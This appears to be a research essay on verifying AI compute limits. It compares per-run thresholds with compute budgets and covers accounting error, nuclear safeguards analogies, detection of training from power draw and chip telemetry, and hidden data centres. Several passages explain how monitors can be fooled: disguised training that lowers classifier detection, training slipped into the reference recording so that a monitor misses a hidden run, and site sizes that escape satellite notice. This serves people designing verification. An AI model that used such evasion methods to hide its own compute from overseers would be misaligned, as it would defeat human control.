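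If the verifier knows only that the example operator's average utilisation was between 35% and 45%, it can conclude only that the fleet delivered between 1.10 × 10^27 and 1.42 × 10^27 FLOP in the year. The difference is about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Whether that much uncertainty is tolerable depends on the rule being verified.

To rule out a large run, the verifier has to show that undeclared compute is below the threshold, H. If R is the unexplained remainder and E is the most by which the true figure could exceed R, then R + E must be less than H. Even if the declared work seems to explain everything, so that R is zero, E must still be less than H. For the example operator, H is 10^26 FLOP, which is 3.2% of peak capacity, or 7.9% of what the fleet delivers at 40% utilisation. If the verifier reserves half the threshold for hidden sites, as Baker and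 colleagues suggest, the tolerance falls to 4% of delivered compute.

To verify a budget, the verifier has to show that T + E ≤ L, where T is the estimated total use, E is the most by which actual use could exceed that estimate, and L is the limit. If estimated use is 80% of the limit, actual use can be up to 25% higher than the estimate without exceeding the limit. This tolerance falls to 11% at 90% of the limit, 5% at 95%, and 1% at 99%.

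The next table gives both tolerances as a percentage of estimated use over one year. The assumptions are 40% utilisation, declared work that appears to explain all the estimated use and, for the budget tolerance, an operator that has used 90% of its budget.

| Fleet (H100s) | Estimated use in a year (FLOP) | Tolerable error: no run of 10^26 FLOP | Tolerable error: budget 90% used |
|---|---|---|---|
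| 10,000 | 1.26 × 10^26 | 79% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 1.26 × 10^27 | 7.9% | 11% |
| 1 million | 1.26 × 10^28 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 20.2 million | 2.5 × 10^29 | 0.04% | 11% |

Verifying a budget can require less accurate measurements than ruling out a single forbidden run by accounting, because the margin under a budget grows with the budget, while a forbidden run stays the same size as the fleet grows. For the operator with 100,000 chips, the two error tolerances are equal when it has used about 93% of its budget. Below that, the budget is easier to verify. With a million chips, the budget would become harder to verify only after the operator had used more than 99% of it.

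Shortening the accounting period makes fast runs easier to detect, but not slow ones. In a monthly balance, a fast run of 10^26 FLOP would stand out because it would use nearly all the compute the example fleet delivers in a month. But an operator that spread the run over a year would use only 7.9% of each month's compute, the same share as in an annual balance. A run could also continue past the end of the year, so a verifier looking for slow runs has to carry forward any doubt from earlier periods, whereas an annual budget restarts the count each year.

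If a budget limits chip-hours, weighted by each chip's peak speed, instead of FLOP, the verifier would not need to know utilisation, only the meter readings and a list of chips. An operator could get more computing from the same allowance by programming its chips better, perhaps twice as much if it raised utilisation from 20% to 40%. A per-run threshold in chip-hours would not help in the same way, because the verifier would still have to find out whether the declared jobs needed all the hours attributed to them.

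For a compute budget measured in FLOP, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each job's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and active seconds. Providers would then add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours they billed. This should reveal a missing job but not a wrong utilisation figure, because a customer billed by the hour pays the same however hard the chip works.

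### Random errors and biased ones

The size of E depends heavily on whether the errors for individual chips are independent. Suppose the verifier's utilisation estimate for each of the 100,000 chips is typically wrong by ten percentage points, in a random direction and independently of the others. Most of the errors cancel, and the fleet's average is wrong by about 0.03 points, or 10^24 FLOP. If every estimate is instead ten points too low, nothing cancels, and the error is 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which buying more meters doesn't reduce.

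The same applies over time. If twelve monthly balances are each wrong by three percentage points of peak capacity, random errors typically add up to about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP over the year, while errors that all go in the same direction add up to 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost as much as a whole forbidden run.

Biased errors probably matter most in compute accounting. Kimpson and colleagues ignore random noise in the power meter because it averages out over a long enough measurement, but uncertainty about energy per operation remains because the operator controls it. Honest operations can also produce bias. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. A verifier that calibrated its estimates only at the fastest or slowest hour could carry much of that error through the year. A 2% error would be 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the example fleet,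 a quarter of a run.

### When the two tasks converge

Monitoring only for large training runs loses much of its supposed simplicity if a verifier has to account for all of an operator's compute to rule one out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would issue signed receipts for the chip's work. To prove that it had trained no model above a threshold, a developer would produce receipts for all the chips in its data centres, including idle ones, show that none of the work contributed to such a run, and show that the total matched the data centres' full capacity.

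The reasoning does not depend on that particular hardware. Showing that a job used 10^25 FLOP takes evidence about that one job, but showing that no job used more than 10^26 FLOP takes evidence about everything the operator did, including work it might prefer not to disclose. A verifier who distrusts the operator therefore cannot leave a large block of chip time unexplained, whether the rule covers all compute or only large training runs.

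In one respect, a per-run threshold requires more of the verifier than a budget does, because the verifier must not only add up the receipts but also find out which ones belong to the same model. Petrie and colleagues would trace each model back to its random starting weights and add up the compute along the way, without counting any of it twice. They acknowledge an open problem with compute that enters indirectly, for instance inside data that the operator presents as ordinary training material.

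Work unrelated to AI also needs an explanation under both rules. Baker and colleagues suggest moving it to other kinds of chips, developing separate checks for it, or letting the verifier inspect it if it is not sensitive.

A per-run threshold and a compute budget differ most in monitoring burden when the verifier broadly trusts the declarations, as a domestic regulator might if false reports carried heavy penalties. Under a threshold, the developer reports only its few largest runs and the regulator examines those. Under a budget, someone still has to compile a total from every job or from the chip-hours, even if the regulator accepts the result without question.

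Even a distrustful verifier can sometimes rule out a large run without checking what every chip is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting the connections between pods of, for example, 128 chips, so that the pods could run text inference but could not efficiently join a large training run. If the example operator put 70,000 of its chips into such pods, the verifier would have to account only for the other 30,000, and the tolerable error would rise from 7.9% to 26% of their estimated use. The chips in pods would still count toward a compute budget.

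This shortcut may hinder permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as video, and better methods of distributed training could defeat it. Whether it works also depends on the threshold. A pod of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation delivers 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is well below a limit of 10^26 but above the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10^24.

Reports from employees are another shortcut. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. An engineer may well know about a secret training run, but far fewer people would know that a company's yearly compute total was 5% higher than it reported.

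### Does sampling refute the argument?

Shavit's scheme looks like a counterexample. A handful of inspections a month would probably catch a large run at the example operator, without anyone adding up the year's compute. The method also scales far better than accounting. For a million chips, the verifier would need about ten times as many inspections, whereas an accounting verifier would need measurements ten times as accurate, which may be impossible if the remaining error is bias.

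Sampling saves most of the verifier's labour and removes the need for a precise total, but the operator still has to keep much the same training records as for a full account.

The saving also depends on the logging firmware that Shavit assumes, or on an equally trustworthy record of what a randomly chosen chip was doing. A verifier with only power meters and the operator's declarations cannot learn this by sampling chips, so it has to account for enough chip time to rule out a hidden run. The argument for convergence is therefore strongest for a distrustful verifier with today's chips, and it would weaken considerably if secure logging became available.

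### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have drawn up balances of this kind for decades. The IAEA, in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines "material unaccounted for", or MUF, as the difference between what a facility's books say it holds and what it finds when it takes stock:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X the material added, Y the material removed, and PE the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. Its books show 110 kg, so if the plant measures 109.5 kg, its MUF is 0.5 kg.

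The IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero when the material comes in countable items, and it investigates any other figure. When a plant processes powders or liquids, the IAEA expects some discrepancy because no measurement is exact. A compute verifier would face both situations. Chips are countable, so a missing one needs an explanation, but the compute they deliver can't be measured exactly, so some discrepancy is to be expected.

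The IAEA publishes the measurement uncertainty it expects when a plant closes its balance. The values go back to operating experience in the 1970s, and each is a standard deviation, the typical size of a random error, relative to the amount of material:

| Type of facility | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fabrication | 0.5% |
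| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

Even a 1% uncertainty is a lot of plutonium at a large plant. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, is 8 kg for plutonium. A plant that processed 8 tonnes a year and took stock once a year would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the material balance alone could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

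A forbidden training run corresponds to the significant quantity. A loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the accounting error to be caught with 95% probability while an honest operator is wrongly accused only 5% of the time. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the standard deviation can therefore be at most 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.4% of the example operator's yearly compute. This limit is tighter than the 7.9% in the earlier table, which treated the error as a firm maximum.

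If compute accounting could achieve the 1% error that the IAEA expects for plutonium reprocessing, an annual balance could rule out such a run in a fleet of up to about 240,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share of world compute implies a fleet of well over a million. A threshold of 10^27 would raise the limit to 2.4 million chips. Nobody has shown that compute accounting can reach 1% error against an operator that tries to deceive it, and the results of Kimpson and colleagues suggest that power meters alone fall far short.

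Some nuclear practices would carry over fairly well. Inspectors do not remeasure the fuel in a running reactor if its core has stayed under seal since the last inspection. Similarly, a verifier could do less checking on a pod of chips that has restricted connections and is watched by cameras. The IAEA also compares what a sender says it shipped with what the receiver measures, and a verifier could compare a cloud provider's bills with its customer's job records in the same way. Finally, the IAEA adds up material unaccounted for (MUF) over successive periods, which can help expose a small loss that recurs in each one.

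The comparison with plutonium fails when a balance looks wrong, because inspectors can weigh the plutonium again but cannot measure past computing again. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. They can recount the chips, but to check past use they have only the surviving logs, meter readings and saved data.

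### False alarms and what follows them

At a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest operator that submits monthly balances has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the errors are independent. Lowering the rate to 1% reduces that chance to 11%, but the verifier then needs better measurements to catch the same run. These figures also assume random errors. If the verifier has set the MFU too high, an honest but inefficient operator will fail every month.

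A verifier therefore needs something to do other than declare a violation. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses:

- Ask for clarification, preferably through a standing commission of experts from both sides.
- Investigate the doubtful facility or activity more closely, with more samples, interviews or tests.
- Use methods that would normally be too intrusive, such as having the compliance tests reveal more than a yes or no, or, as a last resort, reading the operator's code.
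- Demand that the operator turn off some or all of its chips while the investigation continues.
- Impose part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that an operator cannot build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

When the IAEA needs to investigate a facility more closely, it usually takes inventory again, which Baker and colleagues note is slow and expensive. A compute verifier might re-run a larger share of the declared jobs, starting with those whose utilisation looks unusually low. The time and expense of a closer investigation give operators a reason to keep good records.

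Turning off the chips for a week would cost the example operator about $34 million, which is 16.8 million lost chip-hours at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues use in another estimate. The pause would stop a training run in progress but would not reveal whether the operator had already finished one.

An ambiguous balance is easier to settle under an annual compute budget than under a per-run threshold. If the verifier cannot tell whether an operator exceeded its budget by 10^26 FLOP, it can deduct that amount from the next year's budget. For the example operator, this would be about 29 days of computing at 40% utilisation. The deduction might be unfair to an honest operator, but it would keep the two-year total within the combined limit. A per-run violation cannot be corrected this way, because using less compute the next year does not remove a forbidden model that already exists.

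## Experiments: recognising training from power draw and chip telemetry

Both rules would be easier to verify if an inspector could tell from the outside what a chip was doing. Training and inference load a chip differently, which shows in its moment-to-moment power draw. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power draw. Experiments published since then report these rates and also test the detectors against deliberate attempts to disguise the workload, although only on a few chips at a time or in simulation.

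The detectors are either classifiers or signature checks. A classifier learns from labelled examples of training, inference and other work, and sorts new measurements into those categories. A signature check learns only from recordings of the work an operator has declared, and flags anything that looks different. The verifier can use a classifier on a chip whose operator has declared nothing, whereas a signature check requires a recording of every permitted job. A classifier's alarm means that the chip seems to be training a model, but a signature check can show only that the chip is doing something undeclared.

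### Classifying unknown work

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about itself. Once a second, their software read nine counters, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, none of which reveals the model, the data or the code. They recorded 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 chip-hours, on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

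The classifier labelled 30-second windows as training or not training with 98.2% accuracy. When Rahman and Tajdari left one type of chip out of the classifier's training data, its accuracy on undisguised work on that type was still above 99%. Of 286 inference set-ups they examined on an H100, 35% had the same balance of arithmetic to memory traffic as training, so a single average reading would not have been enough and the classifier has to rely on how the readings change over time.

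Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they alternated between disguising training runs and updating the classifier. A classifier trained only on ordinary work missed some disguises completely. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on. Detection of other disguises averaged about 92%, but fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Detection was at least 99.6% for training spread over several chips. This result is encouraging because a forbidden run would need thousands of chips, but no test used more than eight.

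These results also depend on the readings being genuine. Software under the operator's control normally reads the counters, and it could report false values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want tamper-resistant counters and an authenticated channel to the verifier.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. It was still about 95% accurate at 1/256 of the sampling rate, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

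The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's parameters, which inference doesn't have. The chip draws less current during this step because it is mostly moving data in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, each time with a classifier trained on the other three. These classifiers detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the fourth raised detection under that disguise to at least 98%.

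High accuracy on new models does not guarantee high accuracy on new kinds of job. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson rebuilt these classifiers from the published recordings and applied them to new recordings. The version trained on disguised examples labelled every window of prompt reading, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The version trained without them made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows, but missed one hidden training run entirely. Differences in the recording equipment may explain part of this. Even so, a verifier could not have known beforehand which version would fail on which job.

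### Checking a declared signature

Kimpson tested the signature check that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested, using 23.4 hours of current measurements from a probe on one H200. The permitted activities were generating text with a small model, processing prompts with it, and leaving the chip idle.

The check works as follows:

1. Record the permitted work, cut the recording into five-second windows, and describe each window by 25 measures of how the current varies.
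2. Fit a model to those windows that gives any new window a score for how unusual it is.
3. Make a second recording of permitted work and set the threshold so that 5% of its windows score above it.
4. Monitor the chip continuously, and raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, although Kimpson fitted it without any examples of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes inside permitted inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that could be scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

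These results warrant caution. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour, and the test day included no prompt reading. The model had only 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises was adapted to the detector. The hidden run that most resembled permitted work scored only slightly above the threshold.

An alarm is also weak evidence of a violation. During undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update, and so produced no model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

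### When the reference recording is wrong

The check depends entirely on its reference, the recordings of permitted work from which it learns. Inspectors might record text generation but forget that the chip is also allowed to sit idle. In Kimpson's test of this mistake, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. That made it useless, but the inspectors could at least see that something was wrong.

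A slightly different mistake gave no warning. Kimpson left idling out of the recording used to fit the model but included it in the one used to set the threshold. Idling then looked extremely unusual, so the threshold rose high enough to allow it. Training looked less unusual than idling, so the monitor allowed that too. It missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work, so to the verifier it would have looked the same as a working monitor on an honest operator's chip.

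An operator could cause a similar failure by training secretly while the inspectors record the reference. Training during the first recording teaches the model to treat training as normal, and training during the second raises the threshold. The threshold is set so that 5% of windows score above it, so training that makes up about 5% of the recording is enough to raise it into the range of training scores. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work made a hidden run undetectable.

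The verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The monitor made ineffective by idling flagged only 0.17% of such training, so one test would have revealed the problem. But with the 18 added windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. The test therefore has to use training that resembles the permitted work as closely as a hidden run might.

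Inspectors also have to control the chip while they record, and to record on more than one day. When compared with a short reference from a single day, 29% of text generation recorded on other days was flagged as unusual. The recording work is manageable for three kinds of work on one chip, but Kimpson did not test how the effort grows as an operator declares more kinds. Under a budget on all compute, every kind of job on the fleet would need a reference, or the verifier would have to account for it in some other way. A per-run threshold would spare the verifier this work for chips in pods with restricted connections.

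### False alarms across a fleet

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable on a single chip. A fleet of 100,000 chips runs for 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so at that rate it would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day if the verifier judged each chip separately. (This and the other fleet figures in this section are original calculations.) Even at one minute per alarm, dismissing them would take about 560 people working eight-hour shifts. Shavit's sampling scheme, by comparison, would need about 60 chip inspections a year at an operator of this size.

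The 270,000 figure is very uncertain, because a rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low. The data also come almost entirely from an idle chip, while a commercial fleet would be busy for much of the day. The table scales up the available measurements. The two upper limits are the highest rates consistent with Kimpson's data at 95% confidence.

| Measurement on single chips | Scaled to 100,000 chips |
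|---|---|
| Kimpson: one false alarm in 8.8 hours | 270,000 alarms a day |
| Kimpson, idle chip: at most 0.6 an hour | Up to 1.4 million alarms a day |
| Kimpson, text generation: at most 6.3 an hour | Up to 15 million alarms a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari: 3.06% of windows without training | 8.8 million mislabelled 30-second windows a day, if no chip is training |

Kimpson recorded no false alarms during text generation. The limit of 15 million is so high only because half an hour of observation cannot rule out a high rate. For the fleet to raise only one false alarm a day, each chip would have to average about 274 years between false alarms. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take 7.2 million chip-hours without an alarm. One chip could never run that long, but the whole fleet would accumulate those hours in three days if every chip had a probe and the verifier could be sure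 that all the work was permitted.

### Pooling the evidence from a large run

The verifier can count how many chips are in alarm at once instead of judging each chip separately. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for at most about 0.1% of idle time. If that rate held across a fleet of 100,000 chips, up to about 100 would be in false alarm at any moment. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 25,000 chips would put nearly all of them in alarm together for almost four months. Spread over a whole year, the same run would still occupy about 7,900 chips. A verifier that investigated only when 1,000 chips were in alarm at once would catch both versions and ignore scattered false alarms.

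This works only if the false alarms are mostly independent. A software update that changed the pattern of permitted inference could set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. The verifier would then have to investigate, but only one event instead of thousands.

Small jobs are much harder to pick out this way. A job on eight chips adds eight alarms to a background of up to 100. If the verifier waits for 1,000 simultaneous alarms, it will miss the job, and if it responds to eight, it will be responding to false alarms again.

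Adding up the alarms might still reveal many small jobs, but only if the verifier knew the normal false-alarm rate precisely. In Kimpson's recordings, the check flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. In an idle fleet of 100,000 chips, the same change would look like almost 9,000 more chips doing undeclared work.

A power meter for a whole site combines the evidence from all its chips, because it measures their total power draw. In a large training run, all the chips compute for a fraction of a second, exchange results, and start again, so their power draw rises and falls together about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the total power draw of a data centre and searched it for this rhythm. The rhythm of a real run speeds up and slows down, so the paper used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research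 that follows a signal as its frequency drifts.

If N chips work in step, their combined swing in power is N times that of one chip. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of N. The signal from a 25,000-chip run therefore stands out from these fluctuations about 158 times as clearly as the signal from one chip. If the same chips instead ran 3,125 separate eight-chip jobs, the jobs would not be in step with each other, so their combined swing would be about 1/56 as large as the single run's and spread over many frequencies.

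In five-minute simulated recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. The method still worked when the run drew only 20% of the AI power, the lowest share tested. The four-month run in the example would be just above that share. The year-long version would use only about 8% of the chips, so the verifier might need a separate meter for each building or row.

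Against the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found, the method detected only about 27% of five-minute recordings. By accumulating evidence over a full day, it caught 87% of runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. It would have missed nearly all the rest even with longer monitoring. If the verifier started a new one-day test every morning, it would get about one false alarm at the site every 1,000 days, compared with hundreds of thousands a day if it judged each chip separately.

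These results come from a simulation. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part and have not checked it against real data. They also tried five loads that did not train a model, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts and a non-AI program with a cycle similar to that of training. Classifiers labelled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time.

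A power meter cannot distinguish permitted small training runs from a forbidden large one, because the rhythm of the power draw alone does not show the size of the job. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. The electricity company would see the load of a secret site this size, but could not tell from it that the site is an AI data centre.

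### From the kind of work to the amount

Recognising training is most of what a verifier needs to find a large forbidden run. To check a compute budget, it also has to measure how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson and colleagues) derives limits on how well even a perfect power meter can do this. The next table gives the paper's worst-case figures for an A100, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the same time. Each row adds a condition to those above it. The last column applies the same share to the example fleet of 100,000 H100s over a year.

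| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot exclude | Equivalent for the fleet (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw and the number format of the declared work | 116% | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Energy use of the declared work, from re-running it under the same known conditions | 34% | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI jobs they measured | 7.1% | 2.2 × 10^26 |
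| The chip was active throughout, so its background power was never that of a cold chip | 5.9% | 1.9 × 10^26 |

The first limit exceeds 100% because chips process some number formats faster than others, and the hidden work might use a faster format than the declared work. This limit is a theoretical maximum and may not be reachable in practice. But Kimpson and colleagues also built pairs of runs that used the same total energy and could not be told apart by power alone, even though one run in each pair did hidden work equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity.

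Even the limit in the strictest row is above 3.2% of capacity, the size of a hidden 10^26 FLOP run at the example operator. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a trusted on-site measurement of background power would lower the limit to 3.0%, which would be just low enough if the verifier reserved nothing for hidden sites.

A budget again allows more uncertainty. At 40% utilisation, an uncertainty of 5.9% of capacity would be acceptable if the operator had used no more than about 87% of its budget. But the condition in the third row is harder to justify for a budget on all compute, because any kind of hidden work would count towards the budget. Without that condition, the uncertainty is 34% of capacity, and the operator would have to stay below about 54% of its budget.

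The fleet figures are only illustrative, because the measurements come from single A100s. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for many chips together. They also leave open how to account for an operator's freedom to distribute its declared work across the chips as it chooses.

A budget that covers only training requires a classifier as well as a measurement of how much compute is used. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured on their full set of recordings, an operator that spends 10% of its chip time on training would appear to spend 12.6%, compared with the 14% implied by the older classifiers. For the example fleet, the remaining overestimate of 2.6 percentage points amounts to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, a third of a 10^26 FLOP training run. If the operator disguised all its training and the classifier caught only 43% of it, the apparent share would be 7%.

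Even a perfect classifier would show only how many chip-hours went to training. To check a FLOP budget, the verifier would also need the utilisation of those chips, which none of these detectors measures.

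## Chip counts: how complete an inventory can be

The researchers who tested these detectors knew exactly which chips they were measuring, but a real verifier first needs an inventory. The contents of that inventory depend on the rule. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, the verifier must know every site, or linked group of sites, with about 7,900 H100s or more, assuming 40% utilisation. (Conversions between FLOP and chips in this section are original calculations.) A compute budget requires a complete list, including the smallest clusters and any chips the operator rents.

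### Counting from the outside

Epoch AI has the best public count, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to estimate how much could be hidden. Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to named companies. Chinese owners as a group held 1.1 million of the rest, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers held 3.4 million. Epoch AI had found the buildings for only 15% of the total.

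The assignments come from sales figures, not from tracking individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the count starts from chip makers' revenue, converts it into numbers of chips, and divides those among buyers. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. This gives a rough estimate of how many chips Microsoft owns, but it can't reveal whether a particular rack is missing.

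An error in such a count can be larger than an operator's entire fleet. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected a failure to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated the world total by 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, which is ten times the example operator's fleet.

Estimates for a single company can be much more accurate if it publishes figures. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed its number of chips up to 2024 and its power capacity during 2025. From these, Epoch AI estimates that it owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 5% below that figure to 2% above it. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the chips in operation should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. This estimate would be accurate enough for many budgets, since an operator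 that has used 90% of its allowance leaves room for an 11% error. But it relies on the company's own figures, which a company with something to hide could falsify.

The search for buildings has progressed since Koopmanschap and Barten's 15%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database estimates that the sites it covers held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database listed 99 sites in late November. Even at the top of the interval, it misses about a fifth of the world's capacity. The gap is partly deliberate, because Epoch AI favours the largest sites, most of them in the United States, and with some exceptions leaves out those that opened before 2024.

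Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. They then count the cooling units outside each building and the fans on each unit, convert these counts into megawatts (MW), and infer the number of chips from what the owner has been buying. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is usually accurate enough to tell whether a site could support a large training run, but far too imprecise for a yearly compute total. Epoch AI also warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. With recent chips, one site of just under 100 MW could hold as much computing power as the example operator's whole fleet.

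A list of chip owners also doesn't show how much compute each developer uses, which a budget on developers requires. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company. Microsoft also rents some chips from smaller clouds and rents them out to its own customers. A verifier would need a rule for whose budget a rented chip-hour counts against, and the customer records to apply it. Otherwise, it could count the same chips twice or not at all. In September 2026, Epoch AI began to publish estimates of the compute that five leading developers use, including what they rent, but these again depend heavily on disclosures and financial filings. Renting is less of a problem for a per-run threshold, because the owner of the chips can report a very large job whoever the customer is.

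### How small a site can hide

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site must be for outsiders to miss it, relying mostly on evidence about cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its computers fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside such a small building therefore looks unusual from above.

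Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents typically use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units of a type found on 43% of US commercial buildings, and nothing on the outside shows that it holds AI chips.

Lowering the power threshold also increases the number of candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity to a data centre near that lower threshold.

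The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW rests on only one classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and none below. But the sample contained only four smaller data centres, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the true detection limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

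Amazon's standard data centre is evidence against the claim. According to Epoch AI, it can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power, but an operator that wanted to hide might accept the extra expense.

Deliberate hiding makes all the figures less reliable. An operator could generate its own electricity, for example, so that no utility would see the load. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that they are very uncertain how much deliberate hiding could achieve. They do not consider legal and commercial obstacles, or how two rival states would check each other's searches.

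The table below applies their findings to runs of different sizes. It shows the smallest site that could finish each run in a year at 40% utilisation, assuming one kilowatt per chip, as they do.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | Visibility from outside, if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 79 MW | Mostly detectable |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 8 MW | Uncertain: in the untested range |
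| 10^25 | 790 | 0.8 MW | Hard to distinguish |
| 10^24 | 79 | 0.08 MW | Unremarkable |

An operator that wanted to finish the 10^26 run in three months would need about 32,000 H100s, and a site that large should be visible to satellites. Searching for hidden sites therefore does more to slow a secret violation of a 10^26 rule than to prevent one.

The limit also depends more on power than on the number of chips. By CoreWeave's figures, a megawatt of computing equipment runs about 680 H100s. A megawatt runs the equivalent of almost 1,200 H100s at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis and the largest that Epoch AI knows of. As efficiency improves, a site small enough to escape notice will hold more compute.

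### What the proposed agreements would require

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set numerical thresholds: the draft superintelligence treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Some of these also limit how fast a set of chips can compute. The table converts those limits into numbers of H100s, at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

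| Proposal | Bans runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Bans hardware above | Licenses or monitors hardware above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |

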